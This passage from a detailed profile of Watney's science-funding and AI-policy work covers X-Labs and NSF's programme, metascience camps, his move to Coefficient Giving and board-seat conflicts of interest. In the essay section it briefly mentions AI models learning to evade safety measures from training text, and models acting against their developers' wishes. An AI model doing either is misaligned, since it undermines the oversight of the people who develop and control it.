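| X01 | Basic science institutes that choose their own research | Janelia Research Campus, Arc Institute |
| X02 | Temporary teams that build a missing dataset or tool | Focused research organisations |
| X03 | Organisations that find and fund early ideas | Convergent Research, Speculative Technologies |
| X04 | Planning for new labs, at $1–3 million over two years | None named |

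Twenty-five labs would cost between $250 million and $1.25 billion a year. Watney put this at about 1 per cent of the science budgets of NSF, NIH and the Department of Energy. In the earlier version, he said the agencies should pay for the labs from their existing funds. The agencies could start without a new law by using Other Transaction Authority.

No more than 70 per cent of the labs could win a second term, so at least eight of the 25 would lose their funding after seven years, however good their work. This would make room for newcomers, but it is hard to reconcile with the stable careers promised to engineers and staff scientists in the Institute for Progress paper.

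The paper's main evidence is three successes: AlphaFold (which predicts the shapes of proteins), GNoME (which predicts new crystals) and Evo 2 (a model trained on DNA). All three came from well-funded organisations outside universities, which supports Watney's view of how such work should be organised. But AlphaFold and GNoME came from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, and philanthropists paid for the Arc Institute, where researchers built Evo 2, so the examples are poor evidence that such work needs federal money. Watney replied that companies ultimately work for their shareholders and will neglect public goods such as shared datasets. That is plausible, but the best evidence would be important projects that nobody funded, and these are hard to find by looking at successes.

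### NSF's Tech Labs and the question of influence

On 12 December 2025, four months after Watney's paper, NSF announced Tech Labs, a programme to fund full-time teams outside the usual university and company structures, and asked for comments (NSF, 2025). According to APS News' *NSF to issue large, 'flexible' grants to nontraditional teams* (2026), each team would get $10–50 million a year for at least four years through Other Transaction agreements. The Institute for Progress put the programme's total at up to $1 billion over five years and compared it with its own X-Labs framework.

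In May 2026 NSF renamed the programme X-Labs and invited proposals. The first topics were scientific instruments and quantum systems, and NSF later added AI for physical systems. The budget was now $1.5 billion over ten years, more in total than before but less per year, and would support between three and fifteen labs at a time. Kratsios urged other agencies to follow. By December Adam Russell, a veteran of several federal research agencies, headed the programme. IFP's Santi Ruiz interviewed him in *A New Model for Science Funding* (2026).

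The two plans therefore share a name, a range of funding and a legal mechanism, and NSF was already working with IFP. The officials who designed the programme had very probably read Watney's proposal, but NSF has not credited him. In both of its announcements, NSF thanks think tanks, metascience experts, study commissions and the scientific community without naming any of them.

The underlying idea is also older than Watney's version. Adam Marblestone and Sam Rodriques proposed focused research organisations, temporary non-profit teams that each solve one technical problem, in a 2020 memo for the Federation of American Scientists. Ben Reinhardt argued that funders should support organisations instead of projects in an essay that IFP published in January 2022. Watney listed Reinhardt's essay and a later article by Marblestone as further reading, and told APS News that the idea had been "bubbling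 up" for a while. Joda Thongnopnua, an NSF adviser, said in The Scientist's *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative* that such organisations and Janelia had inspired the programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *Team Science needs Teamwork* (2025) called it the first federally funded focused research organisation.

NSF's design also departs from Watney's. It planned to pick two to four teams per topic for a nine-month trial and keep one or two. This is closer to Reinhardt's plan in the same IFP collection as Watney's August paper. *Teaching AI How Science Actually Works*, Reinhardt's paper, proposes starting with 20 pilot organisations and keeping five. NSF chooses the topics, ties money to milestones and wants technology that investors will take up, so its labs resemble Watney's X02 awards. It has no equivalent of his open-ended X01 institutes, and Watney told APS News that he would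 love to see the model used for "more blue sky, basic research".

Watney probably influenced the programme's name and scale, and he may have helped it start sooner. IFP's own standard is counterfactual impact, which here depends on whether NSF would have started something similar without him. It might well have, since many others were promoting the idea, but nothing NSF has published shows this either way.

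### Objections to funding organisations

Inna Vishik, a physicist at the University of California, Davis, welcomed Tech Labs but hoped it would not "cannibalize" NSF's broad support for basic science, The Scientist reported. Watney answered that X-Labs would add to ordinary grants and take only about 1 per cent of the budgets. NSF's version costs a little under 2 per cent of a budget of around $9 billion. This small share would matter more if Congress cut the total. Watney also hoped that a successful programme would grow to five or ten times its initial size.

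Mistakes also matter more when grants are large. Watney acknowledged to APS News that an agency has to "bet on the right team" and supervise it without getting in its way. In the first X-Labs paper, Watney argued that good organisations may be easier to recognise than good projects, and that agencies could judge them over time by their whole record, as investors judge a venture capital firm. However, a science agency has no measure as clear as an investor's profits, and a new lab has no record to judge.

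NSF's milestones are one way to supervise the labs, but they bring back some of the advance planning that Watney wanted to avoid. They suit a team building an instrument much better than a team doing open-ended research.

The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that tenure and promotion reward publications, which may deter academics from joining labs with goals other than publishing, and that universities could lose overhead payments. It suggested temporary posts for professors, full-time places for graduate students, and contracts for the use of university equipment. NSF requires researchers to work full-time after the first nine months, but said it could reimburse their employers.

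The hardest objection is that nobody may be able to tell whether the labs work better than ordinary grants. Watney said the programme would not be "a true experiment" unless it could fail, and expected NSF to collect data for a comparison. But it is hard to make a fair comparison when each topic has only one or two hand-picked teams, with far more money than a normal grant. Nintil's *Limits and Possibilities of Metascience* identifies the difficulty of running experiments and comparing alternatives as the main obstacle for metascience. IFP itself accepted in July 2026 that most ideas for improving science funding lack strong evidence, and proposed that agencies set up units to test them (Institute for Progress' *Science Agencies Need Metascience Units* (2026)). The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) responded to doubts about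 X-Labs by citing what focused research organisations had already built. Those examples show that the model can produce useful tools, but they don't show whether it produces more of them per dollar than ordinary grants.

### The six camps of metascience

On 11 June 2026, a month before he moved to Coefficient Giving, Watney published *The Six Camps of Metascience* in Macroscience with Jenn Gustetic, IFP's new director of metascience. The guide is for officials who might change how they spend billions of dollars because of metascientists' advice, and who ought to know that metascientists want different things.

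According to the Institute for Progress, the camps are open science, research integrity, the metrics of science, innovation economics, the management of research and development, and institutional entrepreneurs. Watney and Gustetic described each camp's diagnosis, remedy, uses in policy and evidence. The open science camp, for example, believes that secrecy permits bad practice and slows discovery, so it wants researchers to share papers and data freely. Its case has historically rested more on values than on measurement, though that is changing. Watney and Gustetic argued that the most durable reforms borrow from several camps.

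In *Contained Experiments, Reproducibility Crisis?, Six Types of Metascience, and Personal Predictions*, the psychologist Mark Rubin proposed merging the last three camps into one "institutional" group and adding theoretical, feminist, critical and developmental metascience. Both lists reflect their authors' interests, as Rubin admitted of his own. Watney and Gustetic gave the most detail on the part of the field where IFP works. Their list is probably more useful to an official deciding how to award grants, but it leaves out the scholars who question metascience itself.

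## The move to Coefficient Giving in 2026

Watney moved from IFP to Coefficient Giving between mid-April and early July 2026, but neither organisation has published the exact dates. He still represented IFP on 10 March, when he discussed the long-run foundations of AI governance on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Watney and Carson, 2026), and again on ChinaTalk on 16 April. When Coefficient Giving announced his appointment on 9 July, he had already begun building a team, so he had probably started somewhat earlier.

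IFP did not mention Watney's departure in its newsletters, though it welcomed three new colleagues in the June issue and four more in July. In August it still listed Stapp as co-CEO but named nobody alongside him, so he appears to run the institute alone. The teams Watney had overseen already had their own directors, which made it easier to do without a second chief executive.

### What the post covers

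Coefficient Giving works with a range of donors and supports causes including global health, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and AI safety. It has directed more than $5 billion in grants since 2014, including over $1 billion in 2025, according to its job advert for Watney's team, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*.

Watney oversees Coefficient Giving's work on US AI policy, its relations with government, and the Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports work on housing, economic growth and scientific progress. According to Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving*, the fund has $120 million to spend over three years, provided by Moskovitz's foundation Good Ventures, Patrick Collison and other donors. Matt Clancy, an economist who once worked at IFP, runs the fund day to day.

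Watney took over US AI policy from Luke Muehlhauser, who had run it as part of a broader team called AI Governance & Policy. Muehlhauser helped recruit Watney to take on the subject, and renamed his own team AI Governance & International Policy. That team may still make some grants on US AI policy, though Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually be responsible for all of them. It has not published a rule for dividing the work until then.

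At least one staff member has moved to Watney's team. Zachary Atran, a former adviser to the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu, joined Coefficient Giving in March 2026. It listed him under Muehlhauser's old team in July, and its page *Zachary Atran* listed him under Watney's by September.

### From writing proposals to paying for them

At IFP, Watney had to persuade officials to adopt the institute's proposals. Coefficient Giving, as a grantmaker, chooses which organisations get money to hire people for that work.

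Coefficient Giving expects each new grantmaker on AI policy to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes far more. IFP spent about $3.6 million in 2024, so one member of Watney's team could fund several think tanks of that size. Grantmakers also look for gaps, recruit founders and help set up organisations, instead of waiting for applications.

In other ways a grantmaker has less control. If a grantee's paper is weak, Watney cannot rewrite it, as he could at IFP, without undermining the independence that makes the grantee credible.

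Outsiders will also find his influence harder to follow. He signed his X-Labs papers, so anyone could compare them with the programme NSF later announced. But if five groups with the same donor call for the same reform, readers may not know about the shared funding. Funders usually don't publicise the grants they refuse, even when a refusal stops an organisation from starting.

Watney expects the main shortage to be people with good judgement, not money. His team advertised total pay of $189,000 to $280,000 for grantmakers, and sought technical knowledge of AI, skill at finding founders, or experience of building political coalitions. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* doubted that people are the main shortage. They complained that organisations plead for staff and then reject thousands of capable applicants, and claimed to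 know five organisations that could absorb another $10 million. If that is right, a funder could spend more without hiring anyone, by giving larger grants to groups it already trusts, but this would do little for Watney's main aim of creating new organisations.

### Why he took the job

In the July announcement, Watney said AI may be the most consequential technology transition in modern history, and that many of the institutions needed to handle it do not exist. He thought philanthropy could help create them.

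Watney set out his reasoning at length that month in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*. The title comes from a 1955 essay by the mathematician John von Neumann, who asked how humanity could survive its own technology. Von Neumann rejected grand solutions such as banning dangerous inventions, and put his hope in many modest decisions. Watney likewise doubts that a single treaty, law or technical breakthrough will make AI safe.

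One reason is that nobody knows which rules will look sensible in two years. Watney gave an example from AI safety research. A few years ago, researchers favoured including their own work in models' training text so that the models would understand what people wanted. Many now think this was a mistake, because the same text can teach a model how to evade safety measures. A law based on the earlier view would have required the practice. He therefore prefers measures that would help under many forecasts, and bodies that can change course when the evidence changes.

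He calls such bodies "wise, capable institutions". A wise institution knows the limits of its knowledge and can still act decisively. A capable one has state capacity, his old theme, which he breaks down into legal powers, flexible funding, technical staff and skill at putting plans into practice. His examples include:

- A fully funded Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that assesses AI models. Watney put the cost at about $84 million a year. The estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which gave the office's current budget as roughly $15 million.
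- Independent auditors who would examine how companies use AI internally as well as what they release.
- An accident investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which works out why aircraft crash.
- A "frontier capabilities observatory", which would spend heavily on computing to find out how far the best models can go on dangerous tasks, so that society has more time to prepare.
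- A reserve of engineers with security clearances who could move quickly between AI companies and government.

Watney wants detailed proposals ready before a crisis, because major laws often follow a shock. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik led the United States to create NASA and the defence research agency DARPA within a year. An AI shock might be a large cyberattack, a sudden advance by a Chinese company, or evidence that a model had acted against its developer's wishes. He warned that without preparation, Congress would choose from whatever proposals were available, including rules written by industry.

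He also cited the Patriot Act, passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, without taking a position on whether it was a good law. Much of the act came from proposals that officials had prepared earlier, which made it easier to pass a sweeping law with little debate. The case shows a risk in his method, since preparation helps only if the ideas are good, and a large funder has much influence over which ideas get prepared.

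The other difficulty is time, because a new federal agency could easily take 12 to 24 months to get a law, a budget and a staff. Watney reported that researchers at AI companies see a realistic chance that AI will begin to improve itself in a self-reinforcing loop within that period. He suggested building some bodies outside government and attaching them to it later, or giving two or three organisations the same mission and letting them try different methods. An outside body could test models, as the non-profit METR already does, but it would be less suited to investigating accidents because it could not force a company to hand over its records.

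Watney sees the parts of his job as one task, since better institutions would help with AI, housing, energy and science. He said that a congressional aide who worked on visas one year may be essential to a bill on science funding the next. He also thinks that a coalition for AI policy will need visible benefits to offer voters, such as faster trials for new medicines. But the goals can conflict. The abundance movement wants the country to build energy and infrastructure faster, and some of that would go to data centres. These speed up AI development, and its risks worry him. Watney did not explain how he would choose between the goals when they conflict.

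His account of those risks was broader than in his work at IFP, which focused on people misusing or stealing AI. In the essay, he took catastrophic risks seriously and was "not at all confident" that the country was on the right track. He included evidence of misaligned models among the events that might force Congress to act. He neither endorsed nor opposed any particular AI bill, and did not discuss whether government should license developers or whether federal law should override state rules. But he did say that people should be ready, in a couple of years, to support measures that would seem radical today.

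### What the new team has done

Little is public beyond the essay and the recruitment. Coefficient Giving extended the application deadline from 23 July to 2 August. It was looking for several grantmakers and a chief of staff to help Watney set strategy across all three parts of his remit. Atran, the one adviser known to be on the team, had joined Coefficient Giving before Watney did.

There is no public record of a grant or a call for proposals from the new team. Coefficient Giving invited AI-related proposals in July, worth $10–30 million in total, but these were for global health. The absence of grants is weak evidence about the team's progress, since a new programme needs time to hire people and investigate applicants.

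### The funder's role in AI policy

Watney took over a programme that already had critics. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through a non-profit called Horizon, for fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics argued that the funder was steering Washington away from harms AI was already causing and towards hypothetical catastrophes. They also suspected that rules designed for catastrophic risk would favour the leading AI companies, which could best afford to comply. Muehlhauser sat on the board of one of those companies, Anthropic, until 2024 while he ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants.

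Watney did not address these critics, but his essay contains a partial defence. He argues that AI companies have money and strong opinions about their own regulation, and that officials will depend on the companies if nobody pays for independent expertise. The companies would also dislike some of his proposals, particularly outside audits of AI that they use only internally. He wants Congress to debate children's safety, jobs and the concentration of power along with catastrophic risk, which partly answers the complaint about present harms.

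He also wants publications and research groups of every political leaning, so that people in each tradition can work out their own view of AI. This would make it harder to accuse the funder of pushing a single line, but Watney's team would still have power over which conservative and progressive groups grew. The team's decisions on groups that oppose all AI regulation, or that want to stop AI development altogether, would be a good test of how wide a range of views it will support.

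### The seat on IFP's board

Watney is still on IFP's board, according to his IFP biography. Directors of a non-profit owe it a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests first when they act for it. Watney now oversees the two programmes at Coefficient Giving from which IFP would most naturally seek money, since IFP works on both AI and innovation policy.

Coefficient Giving is IFP's largest known donor. The last grants on record, which Open Philanthropy made in 2023, were for three years, so IFP would have needed to renew them at about the time Watney changed jobs. Coefficient Giving has not said whether it renewed them or who handled the decision.

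Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers this situation. It requires staff who investigate or recommend grants to disclose former employers, close friends and other ties that overlap with their grants. The legal team then recommends a remedy, such as telling the other people approving the grant, bringing in an independent reviewer, or requiring the staff member to withdraw. The policy also "generally" discourages staff from joining boards, especially those of grantees, and suggests that they become board observers instead. It allows exceptions, presumably including Watney's seat, under conditions that the public summary does not list.

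Other foundations also allow for such ties. The Hewlett Foundation's *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) requires staff members to disclose a seat on a grantee's board as an affiliation. The Mellon Foundation's *Conflicts of Interest and Disclosure Policy* states that the appearance of a conflict can matter as much as a real one.

An organisation has ordinary reasons to keep its founder on the board, since he knows it well and provides some continuity after he stops running it. Coefficient Giving also argues that close ties with grantees give its staff useful information. None of these reasons requires Watney to take part in decisions about IFP's grants, and nobody has shown that he has done so.

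Withdrawing from those decisions would not be enough to make them independent, because the obvious person to decide in Watney's place is Clancy, who now works under him and has his own history with IFP. Coefficient Giving's *Matt Clancy* says Clancy joined the funder in November 2022 as the first head of its innovation policy programme, under which it made IFP's large grants four months later. IFP also listed him as a non-resident senior fellow while he worked for Open Philanthropy. For a decision to be independent, somebody outside Watney's team would have to make it.

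Watney will also judge IFP's competitors. A think tank that wants money for work on AI or science funding may have to apply to his team while he sits on the board of IFP, its rival. Even if he withdrew from every decision about IFP, he could still affect its position by choosing which other groups to support.

Outsiders cannot check how Coefficient Giving manages any of this. Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing staff members' ties to grantees in August 2017, partly to protect their privacy, according to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*. Watney may therefore have withdrawn from all decisions about IFP without public notice. The policy still allows a disclosure when the funder thinks other donors would learn from it, and Coefficient Giving could use that exception to name the person who approves IFP's grants.
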